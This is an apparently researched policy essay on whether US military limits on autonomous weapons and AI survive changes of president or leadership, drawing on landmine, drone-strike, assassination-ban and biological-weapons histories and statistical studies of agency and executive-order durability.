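Even a precise instruction can depend on a leader's priorities. Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires the department to set security standards for AI suppliers, and to weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risk. About three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth issued the memo calling for an "AI-first" force. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system might not do what its makers intend. Officials who work for him can weigh both sides as the law requires while knowing that he favors speed.

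Timing can have the same effect. NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could adopt the newest models quickly. The standard method for assessing models is not due until June 2027, about eight months after that deadline. By the time the assessments begin, the department may already rely on systems that would fail them.

The Senate draft does not directly address the waiver in the directive. Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use that waiver if the draft became law. A future deputy secretary might argue that Congress wrote the waiver into law along with the existing review. Congress could settle this with a sentence stating who may waive the review, for how long, and with whose agreement.

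Many of the current duties will also expire before there has been much turnover. The next president takes office in January 2029, more than a year after the steering committee ends. The yearly reports on autonomous weapons will continue only until December 2029, and the team that assesses AI models will last through 2030. Congress would have to vote to extend any of them.

Secrecy makes breaking a rule less politically risky. Journalists and voters can notice when the department misses a public deadline. But if it puts the important parts of a report to Congress in a classified annex, only members and staff with access can judge the report, and they cannot freely explain their concerns. Turnover on the committees can also weaken oversight as much as turnover at the Pentagon.

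Courts are unlikely to enforce these requirements. Anyone suing over a missing report must show that it caused them a concrete injury, which few people could do. Members of Congress face a similar barrier, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual legislators could not challenge a law for weakening Congress's power. A federal appeals court held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988) that Congress, rather than a judge, should decide whether a report it had demanded was good enough. People can sometimes sue an agency for failing to act, but only if the law requires a specific action. A missed deadline might qualify, but a failure to use "appropriate" judgment probably would not. The main federal law on such suits also excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime.

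Congress can also enforce its requirements by withholding money. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the full Senate draft of the 2027 act, would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress receives a briefing on a project at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center. Another section would hold back funds until the department reports on how it buys software. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. Funding limits are one way for lawmakers to get answers. Congress could do the same for autonomous weapons by withholding part of the deputy secretary's budget until the yearly report arrives. Officials may be more likely to meet a deadline if missing it restricts their travel.

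### Should Congress write the rules into law?

Horowitz sees value in a law on the human role in decisions to use force. A secretary would need Congress's agreement to remove it, which is hard to get quickly or quietly. The law behind the civilian protection center survived the department's request to repeal it, although it did not protect the center's staff.

Repeal is not always difficult, however. The NDAA is so long that negotiators can remove an old provision with little debate, and the Senate's draft contains several repeals on other subjects. A rule on autonomous weapons is safer if someone in Congress cares enough to check each year whether the bill would remove it.

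The main objection is that rules written into law could quickly become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Armed Services Committee, has warned that this could happen within six months. The assessment framework in the 2026 act supports his point. Companies release new leading models many times a year, but the department has a year and a half just to design its method for testing them. If Congress had also set the pass marks, they might have been useless by the time anyone applied them.

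The objection is much weaker against rules about what people must do. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and its requirement for human judgment date from 2012 and have remained in place through several generations of AI. Better models do not make it obsolete to require that a named official approve a weapon, that Congress receive notice of a waiver, or that a human decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress can also adjust its requirements, as it did when it added new reporting duties in three successive acts.

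Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise in which detailed rules would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. That suits test criteria, which need regular correction, but it would be a poor fit for senior review or the nuclear ban. The 2027 act stalled over a war and a voting bill. If those protections had been due for renewal in it, they could have lapsed without any member voting against them.

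## Historical cases of military restraint after a change of president

Congress has only recently begun to legislate on autonomous weapons, so it is too early to tell how well those laws will last. Older limits on American force provide more evidence, and their legal basis varies. Presidents and defense secretaries set landmine policy by memo, while presidential guidance, usually classified, governs drone strikes outside war zones. An executive order bans assassination. A treaty and a criminal statute both back the renunciation of biological weapons.

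### Landmines

A landmine attacks without an operator choosing the target, but the autonomy directive expressly excludes mines. The main American limits on them come from a treaty on how armed forces may use mines and from a separate US policy. President Clinton declined to sign a stricter treaty, the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2020) explains that it would have ruled out using them in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Every president since then has rewritten the policy:

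- February 2004, George W. Bush: mines that stay live indefinitely allowed only in Korea until 2010, and nowhere after that
- 2014, Barack Obama: no production or purchase of anti-personnel mines, and no use outside Korea
- January 2020, Donald Trump: use allowed anywhere, if the mines destroy or deactivate themselves
- June 2022, Joe Biden: a return to limits close to Obama's
- December 2025, Trump: geographic limits removed again

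The stated reasons also alternated between military need and harm to civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2021) reports that the 2020 change followed a review ordered by Secretary Jim Mattis, which the Pentagon said had found a "critical capability gap". The White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022) says that Biden restored the limits because mines harm civilians, including children, long after a war ends. In December 2025 Hegseth said that the United States faced one of the most dangerous security environments in its history.

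Reversals of landmine policy have become faster. Obama took more than five years to change the policy he inherited, Trump took three years, Biden took 17 months, and Trump took less than 11 months in his second term. Officials could reuse earlier work, and the memo from the Department of War (2025) repeats whole sentences from the one the Department of Defense issued in 2020. Whether the White House or the Pentagon set the policy made little difference. Trump's first administration moved the decision from the White House to the Pentagon, Biden moved it back, and Trump rescinded Biden's policy when he returned to office.

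The commitment not to use mines that stay live indefinitely has survived every change since 2004, and the 2025 memo keeps it. The memo requires every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that deactivates it. The Amended Mines Protocol, a treaty that the United States joined in 1999, already requires this of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. The policy goes further by covering mines that soldiers place by hand. Commanders also have little use for a mine that might later block their own advance.

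For about two decades, US use of anti-personnel mines changed less than US policy on them. The United States last deployed the mines in quantity in 1991 and used a single one in Afghanistan in 2002, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. It used no more after Trump adopted a permissive policy in 2020. The first major departure from this restraint came without a change of president, when Biden made an exception to his own policy in late 2024 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, where they might slow Russian troops (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

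The second case seems to have come in Iran. Four munitions experts identified American anti-tank mines in photographs from near Shiraz in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CBS News reported the same month that it could not verify the images and that Iranian state television had reported several deaths. The Obama and Biden limits covered anti-personnel mines, so anti-tank mines alone would not have broken them. But the system that carries these mines can also scatter anti-personnel ones.

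Hegseth had asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. A month after that deadline, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking what the policy was. The interim rules let regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies and tell the secretary afterward.

The Army is also making mines easier to use. In May 2026 it tested a truck that laid two minefields without human assistance, using a dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). Since the directive excludes mines, it is unclear whether such a truck would need senior review.

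### Drone strikes outside war zones

In May 2013 Obama approved guidance for strikes and raids against suspected terrorists outside areas of active hostilities. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. It also limited lethal strikes to people who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans.

Trump loosened these rules in two steps. By the end of March 2017 he had declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, which exempted them from the guidance but left its text in force. In October he replaced it with rules that dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and let lower-level officials approve strikes under plans for each country. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* objects that the new rules let the president quickly give agencies even more flexibility when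 they request it.

The 2017 rules kept near certainty of no civilian harm as the default standard. But The New York Times reported in 2021 that plans for some countries had applied a lower standard to adult men. As with the autonomy directive, officials kept the best-known phrase but relaxed the provisions around it.

Biden suspended the Trump rules on his first day in office and replaced them in October 2022. According to Kokotakis (2023), his memorandum required the president to approve each strike and applied the near-certainty standard everywhere except Iraq and Syria. The Associated Press reported that this returned policy to where it had stood at the end of Obama's presidency and gave more weight to protecting civilians.

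That memorandum lasted 27 months. Trump rescinded it on 30 January 2025, ten days after returning to office, and brought back his 2017 rules. His spokesman blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy preventing our warfighters from doing their job" (Washington Examiner, *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*, 2025). Hegseth then signed a directive that eased limits on commanders and widened the range of people they could target (CBS News, *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*).

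Congress had no power to block any of this, but a 2017 law requires presidents to tell it when they change the framework for using force. Biden's White House (2022) sent a notice within weeks of his memorandum, and the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks for the United States' Use* (2026) gives the date on which Trump rescinded the memorandum. The 2017 law and the newer duty to brief Congress on changes to the autonomy directive only make reversals easier to notice.

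The same report shows how little outsiders can learn about whether rules are still followed in practice. It names the 2017 rules as the policy for direct action and defends the strikes on suspected drug boats that began in September 2025 as self-defense, but it does not say whether those strikes had to meet the rules' standard on civilians. The Pentagon had also shed most of the staff of its civilian harm program by then, so commanders had less help meeting any standard.

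### The ban on assassination

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. The committee proposed a law to make assassination a crime except in war. President Ford's administration blocked it, and in February 1976 Ford issued an executive order instead, partly to head off Congress, according to Just Security's *Khamenei's Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban*.

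Ford's order forbade government employees to engage in "political assassination". Jimmy Carter's 1978 replacement dropped the word "political" and extended the ban to anyone acting for the government. Ronald Reagan kept Carter's wording in Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which also forbids indirect participation. No president has changed that wording since.

None of the orders defines assassination. Fredman recounts in *Covert Action, Loss of Life, and the Prohibition on Assassination* that in the late 1980s CIA lawyers searched the Ford administration's records for an explanation and found nothing further in writing. So government lawyers decided what the ban covered, usually after a crisis had made the ban inconvenient.

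The first crisis came under Reagan, who had signed the current order. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed the compound of the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi after a bombing in Berlin killed US soldiers. Reagan's officials argued that self-defense was not assassination, and that they had aimed at a command center rather than at Qaddafi. The Department of the Army's legal memo *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (November 1989) cited the raid as a precedent and concluded that the ban on assassination did not cover killing enemy combatants in war, or people who posed an immediate threat to Americans in peacetime.

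Events in Panama that autumn suggest the ban still had some effect. Officers plotting against the dictator Manuel Noriega reportedly asked for American help and did not get it, allegedly because Noriega might die in the coup. Two months later President George H. W. Bush invaded. The Justice Department then advised that the order did not necessarily bar help for a violent coup, as long as nobody specifically intended to kill the leader. Fredman, a CIA lawyer, writes that the agency reviewed every operation that might cause deaths, and that proposals for political assassination had been rare or absent since 1975.

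Later presidents built on these readings. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed Saddam Hussein's command buildings, and his opponents in Washington hoped he would be inside. "We targeted all the places where Saddam might have been," Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, later admitted. Bill Clinton's officials reused the argument about command centers to justify strikes on Osama bin Laden. In 2003, George W. Bush bombed a compound where he believed Saddam was staying. Under Obama, the State Department's legal adviser defended drone strikes on al-Qaeda leaders as lawful acts of war. In January 2020, Trump extended targeted killing to an official of a foreign state when a drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

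Biden left the order in force, and so did Trump when he returned. On 28 February 2026, a strike at the start of a war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Just Security describes the strike as a joint US-Israeli operation. Usher (2026) writes in *Killing Khamenei* that Israeli aircraft carried it out while the United States supplied Khamenei's location and suppressed Iranian air defenses. On that account, the American role would fall under the order's clause on indirect participation if the killing counts as an assassination.

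The lawyers Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt argue that Khamenei was a lawful target and that the word "assassination" is misplaced. Usher, a former CIA officer, disagrees because no armed conflict was under way when the first missiles were fired, so the 1989 exception for war did not yet apply. The government could reply that Iran's nuclear program and support for armed groups already amounted to an attack. According to Usher, the government had offered no legal theory for the killing as of June 2026.

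The ban on assassination has stayed on paper through nine changes of president, but it now does little to constrain a president who wants a foreign leader dead. Turnover explains only part of this, since Reagan's own lawyers began weakening the ban. Repeal was never worth the trouble, because a president would have had to defend assassination in public, and lawyers could remove most of the restrictions in a classified opinion.

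### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He said their effects were massive, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable, and he limited American research to defense. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. Workers destroyed the military's stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of the main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a cancer research center.

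President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but any president could have reversed that decision alone until the United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1972. The Senate approved it in December 1974, and President Ford ratified it the next month. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which the first President Bush signed in May 1990, made the same conduct a federal crime that can carry a life sentence.

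The statute is harder for a president to undo than the treaty. A party may leave the convention on three months' notice, and presidents have claimed the power to withdraw from treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with a missile defense treaty in 2001. The criminal law would remain in force after a withdrawal, and only Congress can repeal it, although the president's Justice Department decides whom to prosecute.

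Every president since Nixon has kept his renunciation of biological weapons, including those who distrusted the treaty banning them. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty and expanded defensive research. George W. Bush rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, and Obama declined to revive talks on it. In September 2025 Trump, who had rescinded Biden's rules on drone strikes, promised the United Nations that he would work to enforce the treaty with the help of AI.

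Nixon's ban on biological weapons has held up well in practice, but not perfectly. In 1975 the Church Committee revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite Nixon's order. In 2001 The New York Times reported that US agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of making biological agents. Officials called this defensive work, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, but some arms control experts thought it went beyond what the treaty permits. There is no public evidence that the United States has restarted an offensive program.

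### Did the restraint last because nobody wanted the weapon?

The military had real doubts about biological weapons, which take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because biological weapons are cheap, they would have helped poorer countries more than the United States, so banning them suited American interests. These points probably explain most of Nixon's decision to renounce them.

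These reasons are less convincing as an explanation for the five decades of restraint that followed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some biological weapons capability in 1969, and trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that airborne germs could infect animals over large areas. Soviet leaders also saw military value in these weapons. They ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, as the United States did, and then secretly built a program that employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Genetic engineering also gave later American planners new reasons to reconsider Nixon's decision.

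By then, a president who wanted the weapons back would have needed new factories, new specialists and a change in the law. Destroying the stocks, closing the plants and passing the statute all made the policy harder to reverse, at a time when few people objected.

In the same 1969 announcement, Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal chemical weapons. The United States stopped producing them that year, but no treaty or statute made the pause permanent, and Reagan's administration resumed production in 1987. American officers also valued chemical weapons more than biological weapons, so it is unclear how much the resumption was due to weaker legal limits and how much to stronger demand.

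Most likely, doubts about the weapons made the commitment easy to accept, and the treaty and statute then helped it survive as those doubts weakened. The Soviet program shows that a legal commitment alone was not enough. Unlike Soviet officials, American officials worked under a press, a Congress and courts that could expose or punish a violation.

### The limits of comparing four cases

How firmly a restraint is fixed in law depends partly on how much leaders want to keep the option it rules out. Ford ratified the biological weapons treaty in January 1975, after the stocks were gone. About a year later he resisted a statute against assassination because his administration wanted to preserve the president's freedom to act. If leaders accept strong legal limits mainly on things they do not expect to need, restraints with strong legal backing will last longer than others even if the law itself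 has no effect.

A fair test would need cases in which a strong legal limit covers a weapon that armed forces want, and the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, has recently provided some. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow, and that all five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine declared its own obligations suspended, although the treaty does not permit that. But the treaty had 166 members before these exits, and most of them stayed. Treaties can therefore fail when a weapon becomes valuable, though leaving this one required public notice and a six-month wait.

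The opposite test would be a weak limit on an unwanted weapon. Nixon's renunciation fit that description until 1975, but the presidency changed hands only once in that time, from Nixon to a vice president of his own party.

The renunciation's survival through ten changes of president can also create false confidence. Even if each change had carried a 26 percent chance of repeal, the renunciation would still have survived all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The reversals are just as hard to generalize from. Trump and Biden made all the changes to landmine and drone policy since 2017, so the pattern may reflect two rival presidents more than presidential turnover in general.

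These four cases are well-known American restraints, chosen because their legal bases differ. Such a list is unlikely to include a limit that officials quietly abandoned decades ago. The cases also follow decisions made in Washington, so they are poorly suited to detecting the influence of military culture, which may have been a source of restraint in the Second World War.

These cases show how restraints fail more clearly than how often they fail. A successor can replace the text of a policy, as with the drone rules, or keep the text and reinterpret it, as with the assassination ban. The same leader can also make an exception, as Biden did with landmines. A statute stops a successor from replacing the text but only partly prevents reinterpretation and exceptions, which matters for any law that requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term.

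| Restraint | Instrument and dates | Who changed it, and the stated reason | Formal survival | Working survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine limits | Presidential and department policy, 2014 | Trump in 2020 and 2025, for military need; Biden in 2022, to protect civilians | Lost after two of three changes of president, and restored after the other | Almost no use from 1991; transfers to Ukraine in 2024; apparent use of anti-tank mines in Iran in 2026 |
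| Drone-strike rules | Presidential guidance, 2013 | Trump in 2017 and 2025, for flexibility and speed; Biden in 2022, to protect civilians | Lost after two of three changes of president, and restored after the other | Uncertain, because of exemptions and secrecy |
| Assassination ban | Executive orders, 1976, 1978 and 1981 | Carter widened it; lawyers from Reagan's time onward narrowed it, citing self-defense and war | Intact after nine changes of president | Some early effect; little remained by 2026 |
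| Biological weapons renunciation | Presidential decision, 1969; treaty, ratified 1975; statute, signed 1990 | Nixon, Ford and the first Bush strengthened it, citing the weapons' uncontrollable effects and later terrorism | Intact after ten changes of president | Strong, apart from the CIA's toxin and disputed defensive research |

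## Statistical studies of rules, agencies and executives after turnover

Four cases are too few to show how often limits survive a change of leader. Political scientists have gathered much larger samples of US agencies, executive orders, programs and laws, and economists have done similar work on companies. None of these samples consists of AI rules, but they give rough base rates and help to test whether successors target what their opponents left behind and whether statutes slow successors down.

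### How to measure the life of a rule

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, treats each year of each rule's life as a separate observation, so a ten-year-old rule still in force counts as ten years without a repeal. This avoids the problems with two simpler measures. The share of rules that have ended so far is misleading because a rule made last year has had little time to fail, and the average age at which rules ended leaves out every rule still in force.

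The hazard is the chance that a rule ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. A hazard ratio compares the hazard in two situations. A ratio of 2 means that a rule is twice as likely to end in any given year, which is not the same as being twice as likely to end eventually. A common version, the Cox model, has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, and x is 1 if some circumstance applies, such as a hostile president, and 0 otherwise. The researcher estimates β from the data, and e^β is the hazard ratio.

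### Agencies under a hostile president

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, applied this method to 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 (59 percent) had been terminated, although the article gives the figure as 62 percent. Many scholars had believed that agencies are almost never terminated. In the best-known earlier count, Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations, but he left out every agency created after 1923 and terminated before 1973.

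Lewis estimated that an agency's yearly risk of termination is about two-thirds higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began (β = 0.52, a hazard ratio of about 1.68).

Turning that into a probability requires a starting level of risk. Lewis's main model covers 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years, an average hazard of 0.0388 a year. The other party held the White House in about 46 percent of those years. If h is the hazard under a president of the founding party, then

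0.54h + 0.46 × 1.68h = 0.0388

This gives an h of about 0.0295, and a hazard of about 0.0496 under a president of the other party. Over a four-year term, the chance that an agency ends is 1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁴, or 11 percent, at the first rate and 1 − (1 − 0.0496)⁴, or 18 percent, at the second. About seven more agencies in every hundred therefore end over a term under a president of the other party. This is approximate because it assumes the two groups of years are alike in every other way.

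Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard of those created by executive action. The effects multiply in this model, so a statutory agency under a hostile president was somewhat safer than a non-statutory agency under a friendly one, with a hazard ratio of e^(0.52 − 0.73), or 0.81. That is encouraging for anyone who wants Congress to write senior review of autonomous weapons into law. But Congress may have passed statutes mainly for agencies that already had strong support, which would have protected them anyway.

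An agency's hazard of termination was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and the House of Representatives as under divided government. Agencies founded when one party controlled the government were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years if the other party then took full control. War raised the hazard about two and a half times. Lewis attributes this to presidents reorganizing the government to mobilize, and it fits the older observation that rulers break their commitments under the strain of war.

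Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied agencies from the same period and found that, contrary to a long-held belief, the risk of termination does not simply fall as an agency gets older. They argue that politicians end an agency only after learning how it performs, so a new agency faces little risk at first. Almost every AI rule is young, and a quiet first few years may only mean that nobody has yet looked at it closely.

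James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to end agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were at no greater risk, which suggests that good work may not protect a testing office. The study also suggests that a new defense secretary might want to undo a predecessor's policies even if both serve the same party, though British ministers generally face fewer obstacles than American officials.

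Both studies of American agencies record when an organization ended, even if its work continued elsewhere. Lewis notes that when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated transport, it created a new board to carry out the remaining functions. Conversely, the Pentagon's test office would count as surviving in such data, even though it lost about half its staff in 2025. Lewis leaves out advisory commissions and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, so the results may not apply to small AI offices.

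Making agencies hard to end has a drawback. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warns that if the longest-lived agencies are also those most immune from presidential direction, presidents could lose the ability to manage the executive branch. An AI safety office that no president could redirect would add slightly to that problem.

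### Which executive orders presidents revoke

An executive order resembles the autonomy directive more than an agency does, because one person can cancel it with a signature. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) used survival analysis to study how long executive orders issued from 1937 to 2013 lasted. The results supported the theory that presidents revoke orders when they disagree with the politics of the presidents who issued them.

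Later work partly confirmed this finding but showed that the estimates were fragile. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrected the data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president, and extended them to January 2021, covering about 6,500 orders. The estimated effect of most political conditions could be positive, negative or statistically insignificant, depending on which other factors the model included. The effect of disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one later in office held up best. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 also accounts for about 23 percent of revocations in the original data. It revoked about 360 orders, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Reagan gained some publicity for cutting red tape, but few of those revocations changed what the government did.

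To avoid some of these problems, Lowande and Poznansky used a simpler measure, the chance that a president revokes an order during the presidential term after the one in which it was issued. This chance averaged 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when the order was issued. Presidents never revoked 74 percent of the orders in the sample.

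Turnover explains only part of this modest rate. In most revocations, the revoking president belonged to the same party as the one who signed the order, and in 29 percent he had signed it himself. Leaders often update their own rules, as Biden did when he made an exception to his landmine policy.

Presidents can also change an order by amending it. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript by Thrower, reports that presidents revoked 31 percent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21 percent. Presidents were less likely to alter orders when they faced a hostile Congress or an unhappy public, and these pressures restrained revocations more than amendments.

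These studies mostly leave out what happens inside the executive branch, as Thrower acknowledges in a post on the law blog Notice & Comment. Objections from military departments or government lawyers could delay or weaken a revocation, but neither effect would appear in a record of presidents' signatures.

### The revocations of 2025

Presidents used to revoke a few of their predecessor's orders in their first year. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017, according to *Between Two Fires*. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single order. They included Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked roughly two in five of Biden's 162 executive orders that day, compared with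 an average of 11 percent over a whole term.

The next day Trump revoked much older orders, including one Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965 that barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment. Johnson's order had survived ten changes of president, the same number as Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, which a treaty and a criminal statute reinforce. Trump also revoked Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice. A year earlier, Lowande and Poznansky had used Clinton's policy as an example of executive action that lasts even when later presidents oppose it.

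The historical average rate is probably too low for the current period, although one president's first two days are not enough to establish a new long-run rate. Trump and Biden have also reversed each other's policies on landmines and drone strikes. If later presidents continue this way, rules that depend on a president's signature will last a much shorter time than the figures from 1937 to 2021 imply.

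### Actions that are hard to undo

Some orders last because revoking them would achieve little. A president can stop building a border wall, for example, but the finished sections remain. Lowande and Poznansky separate orders that release, move, alter or assign government property or staff from those that set policy for officials to carry out later. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second. After adjusting for political conditions, the difference in the following term was about 6.6 percentage points.

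The sorting was rough, because software classified 63 percent of the orders from phrases in their titles and the researchers had to assume that officials carried out what each order required. But two people coding the same sample by hand agreed 89 percent of the time, so the distinction is clear enough to use.

By this standard most AI safety limits are fragile. A requirement to test a weapon or obtain approval works only if officials keep enforcing it, so revoking it has an immediate effect. Buying 10,000 autonomous drones is much harder to reverse, because the factories, contracts and trained units outlast the leader who ordered them. A permissive leader can therefore have a more lasting effect than a cautious one, even if both sign the same number of orders. Nixon made his limits on biological weapons harder to reverse by having the stocks destroyed.

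Publishing information is one of the few safety measures that a successor cannot undo. Lowande and Poznansky point out that a president cannot make declassified information secret again. If a defense secretary released the number of senior reviews and waivers for past years, the next secretary could stop publishing new figures but could not withdraw those already released.

### Laws, programs and referendums

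In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied when Congress amends significant laws. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones, which could entrench the policies they wanted. Executive orders, by contrast, are more likely to be undone if they were issued during one-party control. This may be because a unified party can write a statute that its opponents lack the votes to reopen, while an order has no such protection.

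This matters for the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons, which have supporters in both parties despite underlying disagreements. A compromise may pass more easily but need amending sooner. However, an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so an amended law has not necessarily failed.

In their 2010 article *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell studied programs instead of whole laws. They followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often restructured or ended them. Programs were more vulnerable when the partisan makeup of Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that created them. The measure includes spending cuts as well as termination, so it can detect some programs that exist mainly on paper. But spending is an imperfect sign of whether a program works, and the sample leaves out defense.

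In all these studies, it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise. If a rule survives for 20 years, a later government might have adopted it anyway. To address this, *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares more than 800 US state policies that voters approved or rejected since 1900, all by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed should have had similar support, so which ones passed was close to random.

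Narrowly passing a policy, rather than narrowly failing to, raised the chance that it was in place a century later by about 40 percentage points, from just under 40 percent to just under 80 percent. Most of the increase in the share of failed policies in place came in the first few decades.

Freitas-Groff found that attention faded after the vote and neither side returned to the issue. There was little sign that policies lasted because they had won new supporters or changed people's minds, which is evidence against the theory that rules survive by building a constituency, at least for state referendums. Policies that stayed prominent were somewhat less persistent, so an obscure testing rule might outlast a well-known ban. This is worrying for AI limits, which now feature in elections, lawsuits and budget disputes.

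The results cover policies that voters decided in US states, where successors may need another vote or an act of the legislature to reverse them. Freitas-Groff guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that companies' policies don't last as long as public ones.

### Do chief executives change companies?

In *Managing with Style*, a 2003 article, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tried to isolate the influence of individual managers by following about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large US companies between 1969 and 1999. After accounting for lasting differences between companies and for general trends, they found that who was in charge helped to explain investment, borrowing, acquisitions and other decisions. Some managers seemed to borrow heavily and others cautiously at each company they worked for. If safety policy worked the same way, replacing a company's chief executive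 would put its commitments at risk.

Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce challenged this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). They found that when chief executives left for reasons unrelated to policy, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement, their companies' investment and borrowing changed no more than usual. Larger policy changes followed when companies replaced their chief executives for other reasons, such as poor results.

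It is hard to separate a manager's influence from the board's decisions in Bertrand and Schoar's data, because boards do not assign managers at random. A board that has decided to cut costs may hire someone known for cutting costs, and the company's policy and its chief executive will then change together. A sudden death gives a cleaner test because the board did not choose when the chief executive left.

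Slow drift in a company's debt can also look like a manager's style in a standard statistical test. Because debt tends to drift, its average usually differs from one five-year period to the next, whoever is in charge. Fee and his colleagues scrambled the data so that the managers' supposed influence was meaningless, and showed that the test could still produce strong manager effects.

Studying changes of leader after deaths and planned retirements is also limited, because a satisfied board may look for a successor who will carry on as before. If policy then stays the same, this shows that companies can replace a leader without changing policy, but not that any successor would have kept it. The safest reading of both studies is that managers differ and that boards consider those differences when choosing among them.

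This makes the people who choose a company's chief executive at least as important to its safety commitments as the chief executive. A board can protect a safety limit through several successions, or it can hire a chief executive to drop it. But neither study measured safety policy, and founders who control their boards may have far more personal influence than the managers in these samples.

### Injuries, deaths and social responsibility after a change of control

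Injury and death records come closer to showing whether a safety commitment still works after turnover, because they reflect what a company does and not just what it has promised. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw matched buyouts with US government injury data. Injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies, but not after they bought private ones. One interpretation is that owners invest more in safety when they are free from pressure for quarterly profits. But the buyers chose which companies to acquire, which could explain some of the improvement.

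Ownership changes in nursing homes had the opposite result. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues estimated in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024) that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11 percent. Healthier patients might choose different homes, so the researchers relied on differences in where patients went that came from how far they lived from each kind of home. Staffing and compliance with care standards declined, which helps explain the additional deaths.

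The contrast suggests that a change of control has no fixed effect on safety. Injured workers cost an employer money through lost time and compensation, while a nursing home can cut staff without losing much revenue if patients and regulators do not notice. New owners of an AI company would similarly have more reason to keep safeguards that customers can check than those that only insiders can see.

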